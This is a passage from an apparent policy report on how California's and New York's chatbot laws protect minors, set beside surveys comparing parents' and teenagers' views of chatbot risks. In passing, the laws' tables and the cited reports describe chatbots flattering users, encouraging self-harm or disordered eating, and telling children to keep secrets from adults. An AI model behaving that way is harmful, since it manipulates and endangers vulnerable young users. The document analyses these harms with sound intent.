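Finally, voters can remove legislators who get the balance wrong. Even the California Chamber of Commerce (2026), which opposed California's bill unless it was amended, preferred the Legislature to ballot initiatives, praising it as the place where "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table". OpenAI and Common Sense Media had proposed a ballot initiative on chatbots earlier that year, then halted it after child-safety groups objected.

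### California's two laws

California's first law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Customer service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants are exempt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), concludes that general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also qualify.

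SB 243 requires a company to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also do three things:

- Tell the minor that the chatbot is AI.
- Remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break.
- Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

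These rules would do little for the 15-year-old who asks about losing weight, since they don't mention dieting. They also share COPPA's weakness, because a company that never learns her age owes her none of the three extra duties.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. It ends the reward for not knowing. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must choose between two approaches:

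- **Determine every user's age.** The company first requests the age bracket recorded on the user's phone or computer. If that doesn't settle the matter, perhaps because the girl is using a web browser, the company must reasonably determine that she is not a minor before treating her as an adult. Under proposed state regulations, a birth date that she typed in herself would not be enough, according to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*.
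- **Give everyone the protections for minors.** The company can then avoid checking ages, but it may not relax the default settings for anyone unless it actually knows that the person is an adult.

The second approach is stricter than its equivalent in the Children's Code. A British maths tutor could turn memory on, while a Californian one would first have to convince the company that he is an adult.

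The default settings turn off push notifications and stop the chatbot from drawing on past conversations in new ones. They also limit a minor to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The girl's mother could allow a third hour for chemistry, but a 17-year-old without a linked parent account could not get one. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that time limits designed for companions make little sense for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork.

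The law is more careful about dangerous guardians. If a company decides that a minor is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, connect the minor directly to a crisis line, or both. It should not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the minor, and it must tell the minor when it does. This would help the boy with a violent father. However, a separate clause requires the company to notify a parent, where practicable, after it learns that its chatbot's conversations have led to serious self-harm, with no exception for dangerous parents.

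Companies must also assess the risks to minors before launching or substantially changing a chatbot. Larger companies must get an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue over actual harm.

A company that excludes minors avoids nearly all of this, though it must still check ages and publish how it does so. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, in 2025 because he feared it would lead companies to ban minors altogether. Adam's Law makes a ban cheaper than serving teenagers, though it doesn't require one.

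The law also seems to create a gap. It repeals SB 243's three duties towards known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its own duties begin on 1 July. The crisis protocol continues in the meantime.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". California's definition is narrower because it requires the system to be capable of meeting social needs. A chatbot for customer service, research or technical help is exempt from New York's law only if it can't respond on other topics. An algebra tutor that will also discuss a quarrel with a friend is probably covered.

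The law lists twelve unsafe features. A company may offer them only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the company has used an approved method to determine this. The law defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. The second condition closes the loophole that this definition appears to share with COPPA, because a company that never asks hasn't determined whether the user is a minor. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York employers' group, objects that requiring age verification contradicts the actual-knowledge standard.

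The approved methods are meant to come from rules under an earlier New York law on social media, the SAFE for Kids Act. Those rules are due to take effect on 25 January 2027, and a temporary standard applies until then. A company may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to prove age, and at least one must avoid government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. It must then delete the information immediately, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

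The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, repayment of profits and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. Unlike California's law, New York's does not give families a right to sue.

### The two lists compared

The lists define harm in three ways. Some entries forbid certain content, such as instructions for self-harm. Others forbid the chatbot from presenting itself as a certain kind of companion or from damaging a minor's relationships with other people. A few concern how the minor uses the chatbot over time.

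| Behaviour | California (SB 1119) | New York (S9051B) | Harm defined by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm, suicide, disordered eating, drugs or alcohol | Encouraging them | Endorsing, promoting or facilitating them | Content |
| Sexual material | Obscene or sexual abuse material | Sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Content |
| Harm to others | Encouraging physical or severe emotional harm | Not listed | Content |
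| Health care | Attempting to diagnose or treat, with an exception for regulated medical products | Not listed | Content |
| Advertising | Adverts in the chat that break the law's limits | Not listed | Content |
| Claims about itself | Claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | Suggesting it is human, alive or emotional, or deceiving minors about being a machine | Relationship |
| Closeness | Romantic interest, claims of special understanding, or encouraging emotional reliance | Implying a personal, professional or authority relationship, or other simulated companionship the attorney general adds | Relationship |
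| Praise | Excessive praise or flattery, disproportionate to the context | Flattery or sycophancy | Relationship |
| Opinions and appeals | Not listed | Personal opinions or emotional appeals | Relationship |
| Questions about feelings | Not listed | Raising the user's emotions beyond a direct response | Relationship |
| Secrecy and isolation | Discouraging a minor from telling adults about health or safety concerns, or helping to hide use | Encouraging secrecy, isolation or not seeking help | Relationship |
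| Spending | Soliciting gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship | Not listed | Relationship |
| Memory | Off by default | Using personal information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | Pattern of use |
| Time and return visits | Discouraging breaks or urging frequent return | Putting engagement above safety guardrails | Pattern of use |

California requires "reasonable measures" to prevent the behaviours on its list, so a company that has trained and tested its model carefully has a defence if one reply goes wrong. New York's law covers features that produce a forbidden reply "at any point" in a conversation. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, has asked whether a single unexpected reply could make a company liable. OpenAI's eating-disorder scores suggest that no current developer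 can promise perfect behaviour, so much will depend on when the attorney general chooses to sue.

New York's memory rule could also prevent an assistant from protecting someone. Suppose the girl mentions skipping dinner on Monday and asks about fasting on Thursday. Her assistant may be unable to use Monday's remark, even if it would otherwise recognise a warning sign. Brinsa cites a similar example from the Future of Privacy Forum, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a sweet containing peanuts. California's memory restriction avoids this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety.

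California's law lets parents turn on memory for their children, but New York's doesn't let parents consent to any of the twelve features.

### Where the lists came from

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed New York's bill listing forbidden chatbot behaviour with the office of Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media, drawing on research about AI companions, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. More than 300 mental health practitioners in the state endorsed the bill, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies.

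California's list has more sources, including a December 2025 letter in which 42 state attorneys general told AI companies that parents had reported chatbots encouraging eating disorders or telling children to hide a relationship. The Assembly committee's analysis also cites the abandoned ballot measure, the vetoed AB 1064, and a study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. The committee does not mention any minors among the study's participants, so the study is weaker evidence for a rule about children.

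Bereaved families influenced both laws. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, Assemblymember Alex Bores cites Adam Raine's death as a reason to act. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that at the signing Hochul shared a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide. Such cases draw attention to harms that companies have missed, but they are a poor guide to how common a harm is, because people rarely testify about children who got sensible advice from a chatbot.

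Neither the committee's analysis nor Gonzalez's account of how the New York bill was developed mentions consulting teenagers, who also can't vote. California requires companies to test their safety features on children and parents by 2028, but these tests concern whether people can find and use the features, not whether a two-hour limit is sensible.

Companies had more influence. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. SB 1119 also became weaker in some respects between July and September. Legislators changed annual audits to every two years and removed punitive damages and a plan to give researchers access to audit data. Company lobbying isn't the only possible reason, since a privacy group had also asked for audits every two years. Still, companies can bargain over a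 legal minimum before it passes, even if they can't afterwards.

### Is "flattery" too vague?

New York's ban on flattery is a good test of whether a legislature can define bad behaviour precisely enough. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, but the final law dropped that limit. The law doesn't define flattery, and the maximum penalty for it is the same as for encouraging suicide.

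Suppose the girl admits that she has been making herself sick, and the assistant replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The Future of Privacy Forum cites this sentence as one that could be either encouragement or illegal flattery. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the forum, told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A cautious company might train its assistant to avoid all such sentences.

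Defenders can reply that the attorney general may issue regulations, which could give examples of acceptable praise. Many laws also use broad words such as "unfair" and leave regulators and courts to work out the details. If the definition were narrow, a company could design a chatbot that flatters children in some way it doesn't cover.

California's experience suggests that better wording is possible. A draft of SB 1119 banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, and industry groups complained that the term was subjective. The final law instead bans praise that is excessive and out of proportion to the context. This wording almost certainly allows "I'm proud of you for telling me that", but it might ban calling a young user a genius for asking about calories. People will still disagree about borderline cases.

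### Effects on adults

Both laws affect people they aren't meant to protect. In New York, an adult who wants an assistant to remember last week's conversation about his divorce may have to prove his age. If he refuses, or the company doesn't check ages, he gets the version for minors.

Defenders can point to methods that avoid government ID and to the duty to delete the evidence. They can also argue that adults lose little when a chatbot stops claiming to be alive. That argument is less persuasive for memory and opinions, which many adults find useful.

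Minors may also lose useful services. Brinsa reports that Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring tools and coding assistants. The Business Council argues that the law would effectively ban minors from important tools. Both groups represent businesses that would bear the costs, but Character.AI's decision to exclude under-18s shows that excluding minors is a realistic response to legal risk.

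### Free speech and California's design code

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to control speech, and companies can argue that a chatbot's replies are speech. The longest relevant court fight concerns a different law, the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which requires online services to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children and set high-privacy defaults. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, sued, and a federal judge blocked the whole act in March 2025.

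A federal appeals court narrowed that order a year later, upholding part of it and cancelling the rest, according to the summary in the Ninth Circuit's *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). NetChoice had made a "facial" challenge, which attacks a law as a whole instead of its use in a particular case. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), NetChoice had not met the demanding standard for such a challenge to the age-estimation rule or to the definition of which services the act covers. But the court agreed that the limits on using children's data and the ban on manipulative design ("dark patterns") were probably too vague. The duty to assess risks before launch also remains blocked, K-12 Dive reports.

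Both sides claimed success. NetChoice counts five of the six provisions it challenged as still blocked, while *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, describes the order as largely reversed. Both accounts can be true because the judge had blocked the entire act, including parts that NetChoice hadn't specifically challenged. Even the parts no longer blocked may go unenforced for some time. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that California agreed to pause enforcement temporarily during an earlier challenge, and NetChoice could renew its case.

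Johnson (2026) is more optimistic in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, noting that the same court upheld California's law on addictive social media feeds in September 2025. Johnson is not neutral, since she advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief supporting the design code, but the rulings do suggest that legislatures can require age checks if they write the rules carefully. Vague bans, such as New York's clause on flattery, look more vulnerable. SB 1119's risk assessments may also face a challenge, since they resemble the duty that is still blocked.

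Chatbots also raise the question of whose speech a law restricts. The Assembly committee's staff argue that nobody chooses the individual words an AI model produces, so a state may restrict those words without silencing a person. A Florida judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence in a case over a 14-year-old's death, though the case settled before a higher court could rule. But some developers write detailed rules for their models' opinions and tone, which makes the replies look more like human expression. Users may also have their own right to receive information.

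The staff also describe SB 1119 as mostly covering statements that an adult would get into legal trouble for making to a child. That is true of sexual material and encouragement to commit suicide, but not of excessive praise, which an adult can legally give a child.

The Ninth Circuit's rulings don't bind courts in New York, where NetChoice sued in November 2026 over two other laws. One requires warning labels on social media, which Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, calls government-scripted speech. The other is the SAFE for Kids Act. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) reports that the group wants a judge to stop the act's rules before they begin in January. If NetChoice succeeds, the chatbot law's temporary standard for age checks could remain in use.

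### Fifty legislatures and Congress

Twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, according to LaCasse, and Ambrose warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork. If a girl travels from Buffalo to Pennsylvania, New York's law no longer covers her, so her assistant could start using Monday's conversation again. Companies can avoid this by following the strictest rule everywhere, but then New York's legislators would in effect set the rules for teenagers in Ohio.

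The laws conflict less on age checks. Colorado also requires companies to estimate ages, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy Colorado and California. Different laws also let states learn from one another. If New York's memory rule causes harm and California's doesn't, other legislatures can copy California.

Congress could set one national standard, but it had not passed a chatbot law for minors by the end of October 2026. The House passed a package of children's online safety measures in June, but differences with the Senate's versions left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee has since advanced four bills, some of them covering chatbots, and several senators have called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version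 Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Senators have also introduced at least two bipartisan bills besides the CHATBOT Act, which Mullin (2026) criticises in the EFF's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*. The SAFE KIDS Act would create a broad framework for safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The other bill, from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted, would require parental safeguards and ban chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI.

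## Do guardians and teenagers see the same risks?

California and New York drew on parents' accounts when they wrote their lists of forbidden chatbot behaviour, and apparently did not consult teenagers. This matters because parents and teenagers often worry about different things, or about the same things to different degrees.

If the 15-year-old's mother doesn't know that her daughter talks to ChatGPT about her best friend, they have a gap in awareness. If she knows but thinks these conversations are much more dangerous than her daughter does, the gap is in severity. They have a gap in values if they agree that the conversations will probably do no damage, but the mother believes a girl should take her troubles to people and the daughter sees nothing wrong with telling a machine.

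Telling the mother more could make her as aware of the risks as her teenager is, and better evidence about harm might reduce their disagreement about how severe those risks are. They could still disagree about values however much information they have, so whoever writes the assistant's rules may have to choose between their views.

### What guardians know

Many parents don't know whether their teenager uses a chatbot. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pew's autumn 2025 survey of teenagers and their parents, 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did. Parents seem to be unsure more often than mistaken. In the full results (Pew Research Center, 2026), 28% of parents didn't know and 18% said no, while 31% of teenagers said they did not use chatbots.

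Comparing totals can hide mistakes, because a parent who wrongly says yes cancels out one who wrongly says no. Matching each parent's answer with their child's avoids this. Common Sense Media's *Conversations Help Young People Navigate AI's Complexities* (2024) reports that only 37% of parents whose teenager had used generative AI knew about it, and 23% believed the teenager had not used it. The sample was 1,045 American parents and their children aged 13 to 18, according to the organization's *New Report Shows Students Are Embracing Artificial Intelligence*. The gap between parents and teenagers looks much larger here than in Pew's survey, perhaps partly because generative AI includes more than chatbots and Pew surveyed parents a year later, when they had had more time to notice.

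Parents may know that their teenager uses a chatbot but not what for. For *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI*, Yu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven teenagers and 13 parents, usually for about an hour each. They also collected 712 posts and 8,533 comments from Reddit, and analysed those that teenagers seemed to have written about generative AI.

The parents mostly assumed that teenagers used these tools for education or to experiment. The teenagers described treating a chatbot as a friend or confidant, and adding bots to group chats. Parents realised that a company might collect a child's name or location, but did not fully appreciate that the child might also tell a chatbot about past traumas, medical records or sex. Yu and colleagues attribute much of this gap to where teenagers hear about new apps, such as influencers' videos, targeted adverts and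 friends.

Twenty interviews can't show how common any of this is. All the parents had used generative AI themselves, so parents in general may know even less. The interviews also took place in early 2024, when parents had to rely on general device controls, shared accounts or checks of the chat history.

Teenagers often don't volunteer the information either. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, 17% of chatbot users said a chatbot had said or shown something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Of those, 33% had told a trusted adult the last time it happened, 53% had not, and the rest preferred not to say.

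Parents can also overestimate how much their teenagers use AI. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Emerging Habits, Hopes and Fears* (2023) surveyed about 1,000 pairs of parents and teenagers in each of the United States, Germany and Japan. Nearly nine in ten German parents thought their teenager used generative AI for tasks such as checking grammar, but about seven in ten teenagers said they did. American parents overestimated analytical uses such as translation but were about right on creative ones.

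### What parents and teenagers write on Reddit

*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of the risks that parents and teenagers mention. It examines public posts from six Reddit forums for parents and two for teenagers about young people's use of AI for company, emotional support, roleplay or sex.

The study started with 3.2 million posts from January 2023 to July 2026. After removing posts such as duplicates, deleted posts and very short ones, the researchers searched the rest for the names of chatbots and general words such as "AI" and "bot". This left 10,780 posts. A language model then kept posts that named a companion app or described someone using any AI system for purposes such as comfort, roleplay or therapy. It excluded posts about a parent's own use. Of the final 1,628 posts, 1,489 came from teenagers' forums and 139 from parents'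 forums.

The researchers developed 20 categories covering uses, risks, benefits and parents' responses. They took most of the initial categories from earlier research and revised them as they read the posts. They found no earlier list of benefits for young people, so they built that list from the posts alone. A larger language model then sorted all 1,628 posts, each of which could belong to several categories or none.

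| What the post mentions | Parents' forums | Teenagers' forums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use for emotional support or advice | 19% | 31% |
| Use for romance or sex | 36% | 25% |
| Use for roleplay or stories | 17% | 16% |
| Any risk | 69% | 31% |
| Risk: sexual or other age-inappropriate content | 47% | 6% |
| Risk: attachment and dependence | 16% | 19% |
| Risk: less contact with real people | 9% | 9% |
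| Any benefit | 30% | 40% |
| Benefit: emotional support and company | 5% | 27% |
| Benefit: entertainment or creativity | 14% | 12% |

To check the model's sorting, two researchers independently classified 100 posts, settled their disagreements and compared their labels with the model's. The model scored 0.85 for sexual content as a risk and 0.84 for attachment, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It scored only 0.57 for emotional support as a benefit, so the contrast between 5% and 27% is less reliable than the one between 47% and 6%.

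Parents and teenagers can also mention a risk about equally often but worry about different aspects of it. Both groups mentioned reduced human contact in about 9% of posts, but parents mostly feared that children would stop confiding in them, while teenagers also described losing contact with friends and partners. On dependence, parents wrote about catching a child on Character.AI after bedtime, and one teenager described a session of about forty hours over two days without sleep or food.

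Parents and teenagers did not always raise the same risks. Teenagers complained about the body standards that chatbots promoted. No parent did, although one had found a chatbot telling a child how to hide an eating disorder. If a girl is thinking about losing weight, a chatbot's remarks about ideal waists could be an early part of the problem, without her mother ever hearing about them.

### Do guardians notice only what leaves a trace?

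Berkane and colleagues explain these contrasts by what a parent can see from outside the conversation. A parent can notice several hours of chatting every night without reading any of it, and explicit messages stand out when a parent scrolls through a chat log. Their example of something hard to notice either way is a teenager venting about a fight with a friend, as the 15-year-old did before she asked how to lose weight.

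If this explanation is right, guardians should talk a lot about sex, a fair amount about overuse and very little about comfort, as they did in these posts. The explanation also fits which apps they mentioned. Parents mentioned general assistants such as ChatGPT about as often as teenagers did, but companion apps only half as often. The exception was PolyBuzz, which parents named more often than teenagers did, typically after finding it on a child's phone.

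Parents' responses also depended on what they could observe. They wrote about restricting access in 39% of posts and about monitoring, mostly by checking chat logs, in 37%. In 32%, they described discussing rules or risks with the child. Only 3% of posts mentioned parents and children using the chatbot together, and those involved young children.

The main contrast holds despite the small number of parenting posts. With 139 posts, the margin of error on the 47% is about 8 percentage points, so the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 55%, still far above 6%. However, the 5% for emotional support represents only seven posts, and the difference between 16% and 19% for attachment is well within the margin of error.

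A more serious problem is that, as Berkane and colleagues acknowledge, parents often go to these forums for help after a shock. A father who finds explicit messages on his son's phone has much more reason to ask strangers what to do than a mother who learns that ChatGPT cheered her daughter up after a quarrel. Parents could notice both kinds of event equally often and still produce these percentages, so the posts may show what alarms parents more than what they can see.

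The filter also affected the two groups unequally. It included any post that named a companion app, even a complaint that Character.AI was down. Teenagers have no particular reason to mention a risk in such posts, so including them lowers every risk percentage for teenagers' forums.

Among posts that mention some risk, sexual or age-inappropriate content appears in about 68% of parents' posts and 21% of teenagers', a ratio of roughly three to one, compared with seven to one across all posts. Attachment and dependence appear in about 23% of parents' posts and 61% of teenagers'. Berkane and colleagues treat the similar overall rates for attachment as evidence that parents notice heavy use, but the gap among posts that mention risk is harder to explain if late-night use is so easy to see.

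The two groups were also writing about children of different ages, since some parents wrote about young children and the teenagers wrote mainly about themselves and their friends. A father alarmed by sexual messages on a 9-year-old's tablet may not disagree with a 17-year-old who enjoys romantic roleplay.

A European survey points in the opposite direction. In *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU*, Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues (2026) surveyed 557 parents and 539 teenagers aged 12 to 17 in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. Twenty percent of parents thought teenagers used AI for companionship, but only 5% of teenagers said they did. For personal advice, the figures were 33% and 18%. Parents underestimated ordinary searches for information, which 39% of them and 56% of teenagers mentioned. If parents knew only about uses that leave a trace, they would probably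 have underestimated companionship and advice. Della Volpe and colleagues suggest that parents may instead be influenced by a popular story about AI replacing people.

However, these percentages are not directly comparable, because the parents seem to have been answering about young people in general. A parent can correctly say that teenagers use AI for companionship even if only one in twenty does. The report also doesn't describe the parents and teenagers as matched pairs.

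Both results could therefore be true. A mother who has read a lot about AI companions may think teenagers everywhere confide in them, yet not know that her own daughter does. A better test would ask each parent what their own child discusses with a chatbot and compare the answer with the child's. The Family Online Safety Institute did roughly this for tasks such as grammar checks and translation, but in its published questions, Pew asked parents only whether their teenager uses chatbots, not what for.

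For now, a plausible reason guardians miss emotional support is that they can't see it, but this is probably not the only reason. If alerts sent parents whole chat logs, parents would see a girl's quarrel with her friend, but they might still find it unremarkable, and she might stop telling the assistant about it.

### How serious each group thinks the risks are

Parents generally say they are more worried than teenagers. Della Volpe and colleagues asked about six harms. Each harm concerned at least 84% of parents and between 56% and 72% of teenagers. The gap was largest for biased information (84% of parents and 56% of teenagers) and smaller for companies collecting personal information without permission (86% and 72%).

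The gap varies widely by country. Averaged over the six harms, Dutch parents and teenagers were 29 percentage points apart, while Polish ones were only 11 apart, mainly because Polish teenagers were much more worried than Dutch ones. A rule that assumes the generations differ might therefore fit Dutch families reasonably well but Polish families badly.

This is only a rough measure of severity, but it is the closest these surveys offer. A parent who is "concerned" about biased information may think it very likely, very harmful, or a bit of both. Parents' answers were also almost the same for all six harms, which may reflect a general unease about AI. Only 18% of parents said they knew a lot or some about the safety features in products that teenagers might use. The six harms did not include sexual content, self-harm or disordered eating, so the survey does not show how seriously parents and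 teenagers take the topics on OpenAI's list of higher-risk areas.

Parents and teenagers differ in which risks worry them, not only in how much they worry. In a 2023 Family Online Safety Institute survey, both groups chose job loss as their main concern overall. Parents' top five also included the loss of critical thinking skills, while teenagers' included new forms of harassment and cyberbullying. Teenagers may rank cyberbullying higher because they expect to be its victims, and they may know better than their parents how it would happen.

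Yu and colleagues found a similar difference in their interviews. Parents worried mainly about data collection, misinformation and inappropriate content. Teenagers were more concerned about becoming addicted to virtual relationships, classmates using AI to spread harmful content in group chats, and people using their personal data without permission to make chatbots or memes. Some of this difference comes from parents' lack of awareness, since a parent who has never heard of a chatbot that imitates a classmate can't judge how harmful it is.

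Older research on social media suggests another reason why teenagers and their parents might judge the same risk differently. Yu and colleagues describe a diary study by Wisniewski and others, in which teenagers recorded the risks they encountered online over an extended period. Most were fairly minor, and experience with minor risks may help teenagers develop resilience and social skills. A teenager who regularly shrugs off strange messages may judge the next one by all the others, while her parents may hear about only the worst one and assume it is typical.

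The same could happen with chatbots, but someone who gradually becomes dependent on one may also get used to behaviour that ought to worry her. The diary study is therefore a reason to ask teenagers about their everyday experience, but not to assume that they are right to be less worried.

### What counts as harm

The clearest disagreement about values is over schoolwork, because both groups know that teenagers use AI for it. In the four European countries, 49% of teenagers said using AI in assignments was innovative and that schools should encourage it, while 49% of parents called it unethical and said it deserved consequences. Common Sense Media (2026) found a similar split in the United States between parents and 12- to 17-year-olds. Showing these parents all of their children's homework prompts would probably not settle the disagreement.

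In Pew's survey, getting emotional support or advice was the only listed use of chatbots by teenagers that a majority of parents opposed. While 18% would be comfortable with their teenager doing this, 58% would not, and most of the rest were unsure. Parents were more accepting of casual conversation, with 28% comfortable and 45% opposed. Among teenagers, 12% had sought emotional support from a chatbot and 16% had used one for casual conversation.

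Pew did not ask parents for their reasons. One mother may fear that a chatbot will give her daughter bad advice, and better evidence about its replies could change her mind. Another may think that comfort should come from people, however good the advice is. Pew asked parents what they would accept, but asked teenagers what they had done. The survey therefore shows that some teenagers' behaviour conflicts with parents' preferences, but not what most teenagers think is right.

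The 2023 survey suggests that some parents apply a different standard to their children than to themselves. Across the three countries, 38% of parents said they would be more comfortable discussing sensitive personal topics with AI than with a human, close to the 43% of teenagers who said the same. The comparison with Pew is loose because the surveys differ in date, country and wording. Still, a parent could consistently hold both views, since many people think adults may take risks that children should not.

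Differences in values also help to explain the Reddit posts. Teenagers mentioned romantic or sexual use in 25% of their posts but described sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk in only 6%. They knew about this use, but most of those who mentioned it did not present it as a danger. Among parenting posts, 27 mentioned a young person using AI for emotional support or advice, but only seven described comfort or company as a benefit. Among teenagers' posts, the numbers were 468 and 403. The categories don't match exactly, but the counts suggest that some parents know about this use and don't regard it as good for the child.

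What parents notice in a chat log depends partly on their values. An explicit message stands out because the parent reading it thinks it should not be there. A calm conversation about sexual orientation might stand out just as much to a parent with strong religious convictions. Parents in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) raised conflicts with family beliefs about sexual identity and politics, while the child-psychology experts in the same study worried more about whether young people would develop social skills.

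Guardians also disagree among themselves. Pew found that three in ten parents in lower-income households would accept their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot, a larger share than in better-off households. Black parents were more comfortable with it than Hispanic or White parents. One possible reason for the income difference is that poorer families can afford fewer alternatives, such as a therapist, but Pew's figures can't confirm this. On Reddit, one parent thought sexual messages to an AI were less worrying than sexual messages to a person.

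Parents disagree about how much protecting they should do. In 2023, 75% of American parents felt they had substantial responsibility for keeping their teenager's use of generative AI safe, compared with 65% of German parents and 30% of Japanese parents. One Japanese parent considered failure necessary and so wanted children to make their own choices. A developer that based its rules on parents' views would have to decide which parents and which countries to follow.

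### Where they agree

Dependence on AI worries both groups. In the American survey published in March 2026, seven in ten parents and six in ten teenagers agreed that, by the time today's teenagers are adults, people will be too dependent on AI to function without it. Common Sense Media also found that 70% of parents and 62% of the young people worried about AI's effect on creativity. In the European survey, 88% of parents and 78% of teenagers said young people need to learn to think critically without AI.

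These questions are mostly about skills and everyday functioning, so they don't show that both groups fear emotional attachment equally. But teenagers mentioned attachment more often than any other risk on Reddit, and they also raised it in the 2024 interviews. Teenagers may therefore support limits on designs that encourage dependence more than they would support a general ban on emotional conversations. That fits young Canadians' proposals for action against addictive chatbot design.

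Misuse of personal data also worried both groups, including 84% of American parents and 76% of the young people. In the 2023 survey, parents in all three countries and American and German teenagers said that openness about how companies handle data was among the things most likely to ease their concerns. Japanese teenagers were more interested in lessons about AI at school.

Neither group has much faith in companies. Only 8% of European parents and 27% of teenagers were confident that AI companies were prioritising teenagers' safety. Many would therefore accept rules from outside:

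| Proposal | European parents in favour | European teenagers in favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear labels on AI-generated content | 88% | 81% |
| Holding companies accountable for serious harm | 85% | 78% |
| Safety tests before release to teenagers | 84% to 88% | 73% |
| Age verification | 84% to 88% | 68% |

Teenagers' support for age verification is notable because verification would restrict them. In the United States, three in four parents and three in four young people supported government oversight of AI.

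But a mother and daughter can both want safety tests and still disagree about what a safe answer is. The mother might fail an assistant that discussed the quarrel for an hour without suggesting someone to talk to, while her daughter might object to one that kept changing the subject to helplines. None of these surveys showed a parent and teenager the same conversation and asked each how likely harm was, how bad it would be and what the assistant should have said.

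## Do platforms and experts see what teenagers report?

Companies can read conversations that guardians never see, but they usually check these conversations against their own rules, and a teenager can have a bad experience that breaks none of those rules. The clearest evidence of this comes from Instagram, because its owner, Meta, measured harm in two ways in the summer of 2021.

### Two ways to count harm on Instagram

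Meta regularly publishes what it calls prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. In its enforcement report for July to September 2021, Meta estimated that 5 or 6 of every 10,000 views on Instagram were of bullying and harassment. A parent who read that figure would probably conclude that bullying was rare.

Meta also surveyed users directly between 27 June and 8 July of the same year. Its internal Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework survey, a copy of which reached a federal court in January 2024, covered 22 kinds of experience. Almost 240,000 people took part, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Each person said whether five of the experiences, chosen at random, had happened in the past seven days, earlier or never.

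Among the 13- to 15-year-olds, 54.1% reported at least one of their five experiences in the past week, compared with 57.3% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 31.2% of people aged 45 or over. These totals measure harm poorly because the 22 experiences included seeing too many adverts and having the app crash, so the answers to individual questions are more useful.

| | Published prevalence | Internal survey |
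| --- | --- | --- |
| What Meta counted | Views of content that broke its rules | People who said something had happened to them |
| Who decided what counted | Meta | The user |
| Bullying | 5 or 6 of every 10,000 views, all ages | 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls aged 13 to 15 were targets in the past week |
| Feeling worse about oneself because of other people's posts | Not counted | 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys aged 13 to 15 in the past week |

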